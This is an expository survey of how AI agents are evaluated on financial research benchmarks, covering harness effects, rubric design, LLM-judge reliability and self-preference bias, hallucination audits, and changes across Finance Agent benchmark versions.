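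Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model writes to itself before it acts or answers. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues left it at each provider's default, which was "medium" for the two GPT models, "high" for the Claude models and "max" for Kimi K3. The same label can mean different amounts of work for different models. At "high", Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 3,300 tokens per question, including its reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 12,400.

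Higher effort settings usually improved results, but with diminishing returns. GPT 5.6 Sol stopped improving at "medium" and did slightly worse above it. Kimi K3 did better and cost less at "max" than at "high", because it made 19.6 tool calls per question instead of 26.7.

### Deciding when to stop

Finance Agent v2 requires the model to submit its answer through a tool, so even a perfect answer gets no credit if the model writes it only as ordinary text. This failure is easy to spot because the trajectory ends with a full answer and no submission.

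Stopping too early is harder to recognise. Zhu, Li and colleagues give an example from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark for tool use. The question is who, in April 2025, was headmistress of the school once attended by the coach of the most successful Olympic women's football team. With the benchmark's own harness, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the coach, Emma Hayes, in three searches, then answered "I do not know" with 17 of its 20 steps unused. With the same search tools in the UniACE harness, it also found the school and correctly named the headmistress, Sarah Creasey.

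The prompts may explain the difference. BFCL's prompt supplied "I do not know" as a fallback answer and gave no example of a multi-stage search. UniACE's prompt included such an example, and its harness regularly prompted the model to list what it still needed to find. But the two harnesses also differed in memory and error handling, and the comparison covers a single question. Zhu, Li and colleagues don't claim to know which difference mattered.

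### Three harnesses for financial research

FrontierFinance is a set of 220 questions that an investment analyst might ask, written by people who had worked in investment research and banking. Each question has a date, and the model must answer as if on that day. The experts broke the ideal answers into 11,543 yes-or-no criteria, an average of 52.5 per question. Three LLM judges vote on each criterion. A system's score on a question is the share of criteria it meets, and its overall score is the average over the questions.

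Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues used three harnesses. The simplest gave each model its provider's web search tool, the second was Finance Agent v2, and the third belongs to their employer, Samaya AI. The table shows results for the first two, with average calls and turns per question for Finance Agent v2.

| Model | Web search | Finance harness | Tool calls | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 49.2% | 16.6 | 7.5 |
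| GPT 5.6 Sol | – | 46.8% | 46.3 | 8.9 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 46.4% | 19.6 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | 46.3% | 24.8 | 25.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.0% | 45.0% | 16.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT 5.5 | 20.7% | 43.5% | 33.7 | 18.6 |
| GLM 5.2 | – | 42.8% | 26.9 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 40.5% | 41.1 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 30.5% | 16.1 | 15.6 |

Three models ran in both harnesses. GPT 5.5 gained 22.8 points from the finance harness and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 12.0, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's score stayed the same. Gemini therefore went from 10 points ahead of GPT 5.5 to 13 points behind it.

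The number of tool calls doesn't explain this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 both made 16.1 per question. But Gemini hardly used the calculator, and its final answers were about half as long. A typical question has more than 50 criteria, and a short answer can't satisfy many of them. Answer length is a plausible explanation at best, because Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues found no clear relation between length and score across the models.

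The finance harness helped most where company filings contained the answer. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 31.3% to 51.0% on data-extraction questions, but only from 27.4% to 30.2% on screening questions, where the model has to find companies that fit a description. Filings support 59% of the criteria for data extraction and 8% of those for screening.

Screening was the hardest of the six question types, with a best score of 36.9% (Kimi K3). Research on whole sectors and economies was the next hardest, with a best score of 40.9% (GPT 5.6 Sol). The paper's abstract gives 33% and 39%, which are lower than the best scores in its results. One screening question asks which medical technology companies stood to gain or lose from the new US administration in 2025. Analysts could reasonably choose different companies, but an answer that discusses the wrong ones loses marks even if everything in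 it is true.

Samaya's own system came first overall, with 56.0% at high effort and 52.9% at its default setting. It differs from the other systems in its models, tools, data index and search software. Nobody ran Claude Fable 5 in Samaya's harness or Samaya's models in the open harness, so there is no way to tell how much of the 6.8-point lead came from the models, the harness or the data.

The company also wrote the questions and criteria. It drew the 220 questions from a pool of over 4,500 and kept the rest for internal development and future releases, so its engineers had access to thousands of similar questions that competitors couldn't see. The reported cost of $1.81 per question, compared with $4.06 for Fable 5, covers the language model but not the data index.

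In Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues' results, the harness and the model have effects of about the same size, which doesn't quite support their conclusion that the harness affects performance more. Three models ran both with web search and in the finance harness. The finance harness added 11.5 points on average over web search, and the gap between the best and worst of the three models was 12.3 points with web search and 14.5 in the finance harness. How much a model gains from a harness also depends heavily on the model.

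### Harness effects outside finance

Harnesses make a large difference in programming too. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Scores differed by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, both models from 2025. Epoch AI also reports that harnesses matter more for weaker models, so the effect on current models may be smaller, though FrontierFinance suggests that it hasn't disappeared.

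Zhang, Motaali and colleagues compared four harnesses that come with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer. One uses the provider's built-in format for tool calls, and another adds worked examples. In the third, "act", the model writes its actions as text, and the fourth, "ReAct", adds written thoughts. Three models attempted the same 15 shopping tasks in each harness.

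| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in tool calls | 73.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| With examples | 73.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Act | 66.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| ReAct | 53.3% | 46.7% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o tied with Sonnet for first place in one harness and came last in another. Its scores differ by up to 26.7 points across harnesses, which is four of the 15 tasks. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues repeated one combination, Sonnet with built-in tool calls, without changing anything, the score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, so chance alone moved it by two tasks. None of the differences between a model's best and worst harness was statistically significant. The strongest evidence of a harness effect is that ReAct was the worst harness for all three models.

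### Separating the model from the harness

Because an agent's score belongs to a model and a harness together, Zhu, Sun and colleagues see an identification problem: if two agents differ in both, the scores can't reveal which one caused the difference. A simple way to write the score of model m in harness h is

S(m, h) = μ + aₘ + b_h + cₘ,h

where μ is the overall average, aₘ is the model's general strength, b_h is how much the harness helps models in general, and cₘ,h is how well this model and this harness suit each other. If two models run in the same harness, b_h cancels and the difference between them is

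S(1, h) − S(2, h) = (a₁ − a₂) + (c₁,h − c₂,h)

The last bracketed term doesn't cancel. On FrontierFinance, GPT 5.5 scored 10.0 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search but 13.0 points higher in the finance harness. Both comparisons are fair, since each tested the two models under identical conditions.

ComtradeBench provides an extreme case in which the model's strength made no difference to the outcome. Its original harness automatically retried failed calls, removed duplicates, fetched every page and submitted the result. On one task, seven models submitted identical data. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues gave these jobs back to the models, the scores ranged from 0 to 1. They propose that the model must make the decisions the benchmark is supposed to measure. If it doesn't, the evaluator should either give it those decisions or describe the score as a result for the whole system.

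### A common harness or the best one for each model

Zhu, Sun and colleagues argue for a common harness. They compare using one to testing graphics chips in the same computer. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks, tools and definition of success, while the surrounding prompts, memory format and handling of tool calls would be the same for every model. The specification would have numbered versions, and nobody would compare scores across versions.

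Zhu, Sun and colleagues argue that a standard harness need not slow innovation, because it would apply only to comparisons between models, not to products. They oppose the suggestion of using a commercial agent such as Claude Code as the common harness. Companies build these products around their own models, they argue, so the test would measure how well a rival's model works with a harness designed for another model. They accept that a controlled test is less realistic, and compare it to a written exam, which complements experience on the job.

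The comparison with graphics chips is imperfect because a model, unlike a chip, can adapt to one kind of harness through training. Mak and colleagues say that developers train their leading models to use a shell, so a common harness with typed tools may put those models at a disadvantage. Using the same harness for every model removes b_h from the comparison but not cₘ,h.

UniACE puts the proposal into practice, and its results support both sides. Zhu, Li and colleagues moved seven benchmarks into a single harness and ran 15 models through more than 400,000 episodes. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on a database task rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, apparently because the new harness made fewer errors parsing its tool calls. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores on three sets of customer-service tasks fell by 11 to 36 points. These comparisons use previously published scores as the baseline, so model versions and other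 conditions may also have changed.

On τ-bench's shopping tasks, GPT-4o had led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0%, but in the common harness it trailed by 28.7% to 55.7%. Zhu, Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed its tool calls or broke the required format. If so, the common harness lowered a stronger model's score because of its style. The reversal shows that rankings depend on the harness, but it also casts doubt on this harness.

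The alternative is to give each model the best harness available. This is closer to how people use models, and it avoids underrating a model because of an awkward interface. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most evaluators use. Epoch AI advises that a standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, but that measuring the most that current AI can do requires using leading products.

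The main danger is tuning to the test. A developer who tries many harnesses on the same tasks and reports the best score will benefit from luck. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60% in each of four harnesses. With 15 independent tasks, the standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 15), or 12.6 points. The best of four independent scores will average about 73%, which is 13 points too high. With 500 tasks, the excess falls to about 2 points. Harness changes that exploit quirks of particular tasks add a bias that a larger test doesn't remove. Developers also spend more time tuning harnesses for their own models than for their rivals'.

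An evaluator can limit these problems by choosing each harness on separate practice tasks, giving every model the same budget, and running the real test once. The evaluator can also run every model in several harnesses and publish all the scores. In FrontierFinance, Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT 5.5 in both harnesses, but its lead was 12.3 points in one and 1.5 in the other. The better choice between GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro depends on which harness the buyer plans to use.

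## Grading answers and the evidence behind them

Every comparison between models or harnesses depends on marking the answers correctly. When a question has one short answer, a program can often mark it by checking for an exact match with a stored answer. The answer to FinRetrieval's question about Stryker's amortisation is $472 million, and a simple conversion rule would let a program accept "$0.472 billion" too. *FrontierScience* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level science problems, includes a set of olympiad questions that a program can mark this way, because each answer is a number, a formula or a short phrase.

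Exact-match grading doesn't work for long research answers. There are many correct ways to explain why Carvana's gross profit per unit rose, and no stored text will match them all. Searching the answer for the right number is also unreliable, since a model could give the correct figure, $7,196, but attribute it to the wrong year. Long answers can also be partly right. *FrontierScience* therefore grades each of its open research questions with a 10-point rubric, a list of criteria that can be checked separately. A language model applies the rubric, and an answer that earns at least 7 points counts as a success.

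### Splitting an expert's answer into checks

For version 1 of the Finance Agent Benchmark, Bigeard and colleagues had GPT-4o draft the checks from each expert's answer, then reviewed them by hand. The five Carvana checks cover the 2019 figure ($2,852), the 2024 figure ($7,196), the growth rate (20.3% a year) and the two reasons for the rise. An LLM judge, a language model used to decide whether an answer meets a criterion, applies the checks one at a time. It accepts rounded figures and ignores style and length.

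The additional contradiction check is meant to catch a model that states all five facts and then adds that profit per car fell. Bigeard and colleagues chose this check because finding a contradiction between two texts is usually more reliable than confirming that they fully agree.

Under a conjunction rule, an answer is correct only if it passes every check. The model that used Carvana's GAAP figures for both years failed two of the five checks, so it gets zero, the same score a model would get for inventing everything.

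The judge receives only the final answer. Models had to list their sources, but Bigeard and colleagues did not grade those sources, so an answer with irrelevant links can score as well as a properly sourced one.

### Partial credit, dealbreakers and all-pass scores

Version 2, described in Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) and since replaced by version 2.1, gives each check a weight and marks some as dealbreakers. These are facts or numbers without which the answer is unsatisfactory. If wᵢ is the weight of check i and sᵢ its score from 0 to 1, then

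score = 0 if any dealbreaker fails, and otherwise Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Vals AI also reports an all-pass score, which gives credit only if every check passes. The best partial-credit score is 65.40%. The best all-pass score is roughly 10 to 15 points lower; Vals AI lists it as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another.

In one published example, a model had to determine whether Centene, a US health insurer, owed policyholders a rebate in 2025 or 2020, in which year it came closer to owing one, and what its medical loss ratios were. The medical loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer spends on medical care, and an insurer owes a rebate if that share falls below 80% or 85%, depending on the type of plan. The model calculated ratios of 91.92% for 2025 and 86.22% for 2020, and concluded that Centene as a whole owed no rebate in either year but came closer in 2020. The answer passed every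 check and scored 100.

If the model had made a small mistake, its grade would have depended on the grading rule. The model mentioned that dividing by premium and service revenue together, which is not how Centene defines the ratio, would give 90.33% and 83.11%. Suppose another model reported those two figures as the ratios but reached the same conclusions. If there were five checks (no rebate in 2025, no rebate in 2020, which year was closer, and the two ratios), that model would pass the first three and miss both ratios.

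| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| All checks must pass | 0 |
| Partial credit, equal weights | 60% |
| Partial credit, each ratio at half the weight of the other checks | 75% |
| Partial credit, either ratio a dealbreaker | 0 |

With a pass mark of 70%, the second row would fail and the third would pass. Which score is appropriate depends on how the answers will be used. Somebody who will check the work before using it can benefit from a 60% answer, while a firm that sends answers straight to clients should care about the all-pass score.

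### Grading the derivation

*BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) grades the steps behind each answer, because a model can reach the right number by a wrong method or make its only mistake in the last line of a long calculation. The benchmark has 928 questions by 52 finance experts, with 15,656 criteria worth 36,241 points. A second expert recalculated each answer and reviewed its rubric. The judges read the final answer and the visible trajectory, including tool calls, tool results and calculations.

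One question is about Udemy, an online course company. It asks how much annual recurring revenue from business customers would grow in a year if existing customers kept spending at the rate of Udemy's large customers and new ones added $25 million. The rubric follows the calculation:

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Current recurring revenue is $527.20 million | 1 |
| The retention rate for large customers is 97% | 3 |
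| Multiply the two | 2 |
| Retained revenue is $511.38 million | 5 |
| New customers add $25 million | 1 |
| Add this to retained revenue | 2 |
| Next year's revenue is $536.38 million | 5 |
| The increase is $9.18 million | 1 |
| Growth is 1.74% | 10 |

These lines add up to 30 points, although Wang and colleagues give the total as 32. A model that makes an error only in the final division gets 20 of the 30. A model that starts with the wrong retention rate loses the 3 points for that rate and another 21 for the amounts that follow from it, so it gets at most 6 even if all its later arithmetic is right. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, recommends judging such follow-on errors against the candidate's own earlier decision. This would distinguish a model that made one mistake from a model that made five, but an investor relying on either answer would still get a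 wrong growth rate.

Across ten models, rubric scores averaged 16 points higher than the share of correct final answers. The two measures ranked 41 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order. The clearest exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat Gemini 3 Flash by 8.7 points on final answers but trailed it by 2.3 on the rubric. One possible reason is that Pro showed less of its working, and a judge can't credit steps that aren't shown.

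Step grading also helps locate failures. Wang and colleagues looked at attempts that earned full marks for finding the data and defining the measure. On these attempts, nine of the ten models scored between 84.1% and 87.6% for calculation. Most of the difference between models therefore arose before the arithmetic, in choosing the right filing, period or definition.

### Auditing factual claims

A rubric covers only what its writer thought of, so an answer can meet every criterion and still contain a false figure. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) combines a rubric with an audit of individual facts. Its 230 tasks come from real requests, 189 in Chinese and 41 in English, and none has a reference answer. They range from saying whether the Nasdaq 100 and QQQ are two different funds to producing a full valuation of a Chinese food company. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 configurations,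 each consisting of a model, a harness and a reasoning setting.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash drafted each rubric from the question alone. Positive criteria are worth 100 points: 20 for completing the task, 35 for explanation and reasoning, 30 for evidence and accuracy, and 15 for scope and applicability. Negative criteria deduct 12 points for a major error, 25 for a critical one and 80 for one that reverses the central concept. A critical error also caps the score at 60, and a reversal caps it at 20. One task is to explain whether Nvidia's share price can still rise if its price-earnings ratio (share price divided by earnings per share) stops rising. It can if earnings grow, so a flat "no" loses 80 points.

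The same model then splits each response into claims that someone could check independently. An auditing agent, running on the related DeepSeek V4 Flash, examines them in two stages. In the first, it looks for support in the trajectory, such as a tool result or a calculation from retrieved numbers. The tested model's own reasoning doesn't count. In the second, it decides whether the claim is true, and searches for further sources if those in the trajectory are insufficient or conflict. There are four outcomes:

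| Outcome | Supported by the trajectory? | True? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Any verdict | Inflation averaged about 3% from 1915 to 1970 (retrieved notes gave this figure, but the book they summarise gives 2.5%) |
| Verified but ungrounded | No | Yes | A correct definition of the cost of capital |
| Unverified | No | Unclear | Core property assets yield 5% to 5.5% when interest rates are high |
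| Hallucinated | No | No | The toy company Pop Mart's shares were up 16.6% for the year (the evidence implies a fall of about 17%) |

The error in the inflation claim came from a source, not from the model. The Pop Mart error is more worrying because the agent had already retrieved a report that the shares were down. Both stages are necessary because, if the evaluator treated every unsupported claim as a hallucination, between 43% and 91% of the claims it flagged would be true, depending on the configuration.

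False claims lower the final score, including those the model copied from a source. With W for the positive points earned, D for penalties and M for the strictest cap,

Q = min{M, max[0, W − D(rubric) − D(audit)]}

Claims that share the same error count as a single error. In one response about BITQ, an exchange-traded fund, the agent attributed the management fee to active stock selection, but the fund passively tracks an index. A 12-point deduction for this error lowered the response's score from 92.5 to 80.5.

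On the rubric alone, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the Pi harness came first with about 95.4 points, but it lost 7.58 points in the audit and fell to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI lost only 0.27 and rose from fifth to first with 89.20, though the top three finished within 0.6 points of one another.

Length was part of the reason. DeepSeek's responses in Pi averaged 127 claims, against 46 for the new leader. Only 0.62% of DeepSeek's claims were hallucinated, but 41.7% of its responses contained at least one hallucination. If errors were independent, a response with 127 claims at that rate would have a 55% chance of containing a hallucination, and one with 46 claims would have a 25% chance. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy a rubric, but also more chances to say something false, which a grader who uses only the rubric doesn't count.

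Zhou and colleagues showed financial experts pairs of answers whose ranking the audit had reversed, without the scores or the models' names. The experts agreed with the audited ranking in 66.1% of pairs and with the original ranking in 19.9%.

### Harnesses and unsupported claims

Nine of the configurations form a complete grid of three models in three harnesses. The table shows the percentage of claims that were true but had no support in the trajectory:

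| Model | Codex CLI | Pi | DSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.2% | 15.5% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.3% | 1.5% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17.3% | 12.2% | 46.9% |

After removing differences between questions, Zhou and colleagues found that harnesses explained 28.6% of the variation in how often models looked things up, while models explained 8.8%. For the quality score, models explained more of the variation (3.7%) than harnesses did (2.4%). The harness therefore affected whether a model looked things up much more than it affected the quality of the answer.

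The cause may be as simple as a difference in instructions. In Pi, DeepSeek was instructed to search when needed and cite its sources, while in DSH it received only the question and the default instructions. The grid compares complete set-ups, so it can't isolate the effect of that difference.

Incomplete records can also make a claim look unsupported. Zhou and colleagues found support for under 1% of Seed-2.1-pro's claims in Trae Work, but they had only partial trajectories for that pairing. Even within the grid, 56.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's responses in Codex CLI had no recorded tool call, yet only 8.3% had no supported claim. Those figures are hard to reconcile unless the call counts missed some tool use. Evaluators comparing grounding should first check that every harness saves everything its tools return.

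The share of true but unsupported claims was about 36% on the two easier task levels and 13% to 16% on the two harder ones. Models apparently answered many simple questions from memory. That does little harm when the claim is a textbook definition, but readers have no source to check an unsupported revenue figure against.

### How often judges are wrong

Zhou and colleagues had experts mark 6,453 of the automated judgments by hand. Two experts labelled each one independently, and a third settled disagreements.

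| Judgment | Sample | Judge agrees with final expert label | Two experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim supported? | 2,126 | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Is it true? | 1,372 | 91.6% | 90.3% |
| Does the answer meet a positive criterion? | 1,827 | 87.1% | 86.4% |
| Does it trigger a negative criterion? | 1,128 | 84.8% | 85.4% |

The experts overruled the judge 684 times, or in 10.6% of cases, about as often as they disagreed with each other. Raw agreement flatters a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

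κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. For the first row κ is 0.81, which implies that chance alone would produce agreement in about 60% of cases. Kappa was lowest, at 0.70, for negative criteria, which carry the largest penalties.

Even an accurate judge can distort the count of rare errors. Hallucinations made up between 0.03% and 2.38% of claims, so if a judge wrongly refuted 1% of true claims, its mistakes could far outnumber the real hallucinations in the best systems. Zhou and colleagues reduce this risk by rechecking every refuted claim against the full response and the saved evidence before deducting points.

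The scoring rule determines how much a judge's mistakes affect the score. Suppose a perfect answer has ten checks and the judge wrongly fails each one independently 2% of the time. Under equal partial credit, the answer loses 2 points out of 100 on average. Under an all-pass rule, it gets zero 18% of the time, since 0.98¹⁰ is about 0.82. Wrongly failing a dealbreaker check also reduces the score to zero.

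Using a panel of judges helps reduce random grading mistakes. Vals AI uses three judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6). If three judges were each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But an ambiguous criterion can mislead all three, and then voting does little to reduce errors.

Judges can also agree on final answers but differ on rubric scores. Wang and colleagues used two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which had kappas above 0.95 on whether final answers were right. Claude's rubric score for GPT-5.5 was 5.3 points higher than Gemini's, so GPT-5.5 ranked first with Claude as the only judge and third with Gemini.

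### Judges that favour their own model family

A judge that gives its own answers high marks may be biased, or the answers may be good. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, distinguished these explanations using criteria that a program can verify. When an answer failed a criterion, judges could be over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

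*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank it. All eight judges favoured their own answers, and seven still did so without a rubric. They favoured answers from their own model family by about as much. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names offers little protection. Judges may instead be responding to a familiar style, since rewriting answers in a uniform style reduced self-preference in *Beyond the Surface* (2025).

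In *AgenticFinBench*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judges rubric items and is also the model in four configurations, so it could favour its own answers. To check, Zhou and colleagues had MiMo-V2.6, from an unrelated family, re-mark the rubric items for 100 questions. DeepSeek's apparent advantage from judging itself was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −0.87 to 0.63), which is good evidence against a large bias in the marking. However, both judges used rubrics that DeepSeek had written, so the test could not detect whether the rubrics themselves favour the kind of answer DeepSeek tends to give.

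### Valid answers that the rubric doesn't expect

A more basic objection to rubrics is that they penalise good answers that differ from the expert's. The all-GAAP Carvana answer is one example, and the Centene question is arguably another. Rebate rules apply to individual plans, and Centene had recorded $294 million in rebate obligations at the end of 2025, so an analyst could reasonably answer "yes, on some plans". Vals AI, however, requires each question to have a single unambiguous answer.

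In *AgenticFinBench*, a response comparing two gold investments advised most individuals to put 70% to 80% of their money in one and the rest in the other. The auditor found no hallucination among the response's 68 claims, but a criterion against such specific advice reduced the score from 89.9 to 60. Advisers would disagree about that penalty, since some of them would have given the same advice.

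*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) classes a rubric's demand for one method as a defect when the question allows several. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues told their experts to include a step only if at least 95 of 100 finance experts would expect it in any perfect answer. This was a rule of thumb that they never tested on 100 experts.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tests a grading criterion directly by taking a good answer that fails it, editing the answer to pass, and checking whether the answer has improved. In one example, a proposed criterion required two separate steps to justify that 29 is prime. Splitting a correct one-step justification in two did not improve it, so the method rejected the criterion.

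*SoK* recommends giving each legitimate approach its own path through the rubric. *SLR-Eval* penalises a software design proposal only if it contradicts a criterion, and leaves it unjudged if it neither matches nor contradicts one. This protects additions to the expert's answer better than alternatives to it. The all-GAAP answer would still lose marks under this rule because its 2024 figure contradicts the expert's.

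When a rubric wrongly rejects unexpected but valid approaches, scores are too low, but the ranking doesn't change if every model takes such approaches equally often, because all of them lose about the same number of points. But suppose 10% of criteria wrongly reject a valid alternative, and one model chooses that alternative 30% of the time while another does so 10% of the time. The first model loses 3 points and the second loses 1. Adding questions would make the estimate of that 2-point gap more precise without shrinking the gap, which is over three times the distance between first and third place in *AgenticFinBench*. An evaluator can estimate the bias by having experts re-mark a sample of each model's failed criteria and comparing how often the rubric was at fault.

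## What financial benchmarks show

Evaluators tested language models on finance with single completions before they built tests that let models use tools. In FinQA, the model calculates an answer from a company report. FinanceBench has 10,231 questions about public companies, each stored with the text that supports its answer. Pauli, Panda and colleagues recount in *FORCE-Bench* (2026) that strong models still struggled with financial facts when FinanceBench appeared in 2023. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can plan a search and find the right filing by itself.

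Vals AI's *TaxEval* (2026) shows that, as models improve, a single-completion test can stop separating old models from new ones even though the best model still misses almost a fifth of the marks. It has more than 1,500 tax questions, which experts wrote and checked. Vals AI stopped testing new models because performance had saturated, with a top score of 80.38% by Muse Spark 1.2. Of the 145 models in the final table, 90 scored between 70% and 76%. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 74.53%, and Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, scored 75.14%.

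Some of the missing fifth is probably hard for any model that answers without looking things up. About 16% of the questions concern updates and current affairs, and Vals AI lists the need for recent data as one reason the hardest questions are hard. Errors in the reference answers may also account for some of it. One published question concerns a married man with an income of $300,000 in 2023, plus $20,000 in interest from corporate bonds, $15,000 in tax-free interest and a $40,000 gain on a work of art. The reference answer for the tax on his investments is $18,280, which is 24% of the corporate interest ($4,800), 28% of the gain ($11,200) and a 3.8% surtax on both ($2,280). But 28% is only the maximum federal rate on collectibles. The couple's total income stays within the 24% bracket, so they owe 24% on the gain and $16,680 in all, an answer that would be marked wrong.

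Models' scores differ much more on questions that require research. On TaxEval, o3 scored 74.57% and GPT-4.1 Nano scored 60.75%, a gap of 14 points. On the first Finance Agent Benchmark, they scored 46.8% and 2.4%, a gap of 44 points. The two benchmarks cover different subjects, so tools may not account for all of the increase in the gap.

### The Finance Agent Benchmark in 2025

Bigeard and colleagues worked with seven experts from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms to decide what an entry-level analyst does. The experts wrote 537 questions in nine categories, and a different expert reviewed each one.

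| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative retrieval | 102 | Salesforce's revenue in the last quarter of 2024 |
| Qualitative retrieval | 97 | Microsoft's products and business model |
| Numerical reasoning | 83 | The share of Amazon's revenue from cloud computing, and its growth |
| Complex retrieval | 29 | Viking Therapeutics' most recent capital raise |
| Adjustments | 43 | The insurer Lemonade's adjusted earnings for 2024 |
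| Beat or miss | 69 | Lam Research's revenue against its own forecasts |
| Trends | 33 | The region where Airbnb's revenue grew most |
| Financial modelling | 47 | How much Amazon could spend on acquisitions |
| Market analysis | 34 | Revenue growth at five large technology companies |

With the four tools described earlier, OpenAI's o3 came first, averaging 46.8% across the nine categories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning came second with 45.9%, well within the margin of error. Claude answered more of the individual questions correctly, 52.0% to o3's 51.4%. The order depends on the choice of average because the three retrieval and arithmetic categories at the top of the table contain more than half of the questions but count for only a third of the category average.

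o3 took 3.1 minutes and cost $3.79 per question. The experts took 16.8 minutes and cost $25.66, or about $91 an hour. These figures compare the cost of producing an answer, not of producing a correct one. At 51.4% accuracy, o3 cost about $7.37 per correct answer, and a firm would still have to pay somebody to find out which answers were correct. The experts' time also excludes any review of their work, and Bigeard and colleagues give no accuracy figure for them, since they wrote the reference answers.

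### How strong and weak models used the tools

The best models of 2025 searched more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 12.1 turns per question, while Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 3.1%, averaged 3.5 turns and 1.7 tool calls. But GPT-4o Mini made the most calls, 24.8 per question, and scored 10.8%. It often kept sending the same failing request to the EDGAR search tool. Llama 4 Maverick instead tried to read saved documents that did not exist.

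Bigeard and colleagues illustrate these habits with trajectories from one question about RTX, an aerospace and defence company. It asks for the contractual obligations from business combinations that RTX expected to use up in each year from 2025 to 2029. The four models approached it differently:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet went through several rounds of searching and reading, and kept checking after its calls had succeeded.
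- Gemini 2.5 Pro made only the calls it needed and got the right answer.
- o1 used the tools in the right order but still answered incorrectly. It made far fewer calls than Claude in the same 200 seconds.
- Llama 4 Maverick ran both kinds of search, then answered without properly reading what it had found.

Gemini's short route worked here, but Bigeard and colleagues think its light use of tools lowered its overall accuracy on the benchmark. The o1 trajectory shows that a sensible sequence of calls can still end in a wrong figure, so the sequence is not a reliable way to judge an agent.

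By 2026, the ability to find documents distinguished models less. Vals AI reports that in version 2 of the benchmark, most leading models used the calculator more than any other tool, while weaker models made more of their calls on unproductive searches. Two published trajectories for valuing a company from its expected future cash flows show the contrast. Claude Opus 4.7 gathered the market data and two filings, ran many calculations in parallel and finished in 12 turns, passing most of the checks. GPT 5.4 Nano took 34 turns and ran only a single calculation in each of 27 of them. Its numbers were close to the expected ones, but not close enough to receive credit.

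### Why the versions do not form one trend line

The benchmark has had four versions, and its leading score has risen with each one:

| Version | Date of result | Leader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2025 | o3 | 46.8% |
| 1.1 | 4 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.37% |
| 2 | 29 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 65.40% |
| 2.1 | 19 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% |

The test changed each time, so the results in the table don't form a single series. Reading them as one would wrongly suggest fast progress up to May 2026, almost none over the summer and a jump in November.

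Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) still has 537 questions, but finance experts rechecked the data. Vals AI replaced many relative dates, such as "current year", with fixed ones. It also changed the search provider, rewrote parts of the prompt, made GPT-5.2 the judge and used the most common of three verdicts. Scores now cover only the 337 private test questions, whereas the original paper used all 537. Vals AI reran every model, so scores within version 1.1 are comparable, but because of these changes, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 46.8% came from better models.

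Vals AI released version 2, a much harder test, on 12 May 2026. It has six tools and 927 questions, 450 of them in the private test set. Vals AI removed the easy retrieval categories, tightened the rounding tolerance and required answers to include points a skilled analyst would add without being asked. Partial credit with dealbreakers replaced the old grading rule. Each model ran three times, with up to two hours per question.

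Version 2 was much harder for the models tested on both versions. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 64.37% to 51.51%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 63.33% to 51.03%, and DeepSeek V4 from 60.39% to 44.08%. Models therefore improved considerably between May and October, despite the apparent standstill in scores. On version 2, Gemini 4 Argon scored almost 14 points more than Opus 4.7, the leader on version 1.1.

Scores moved the other way with version 2.1. Of the 38 highest-ranked models in Vals AI's November table, 24 also appear in the final table for version 2. All but one scored higher on the new version, and the average gain was 6.9 points:

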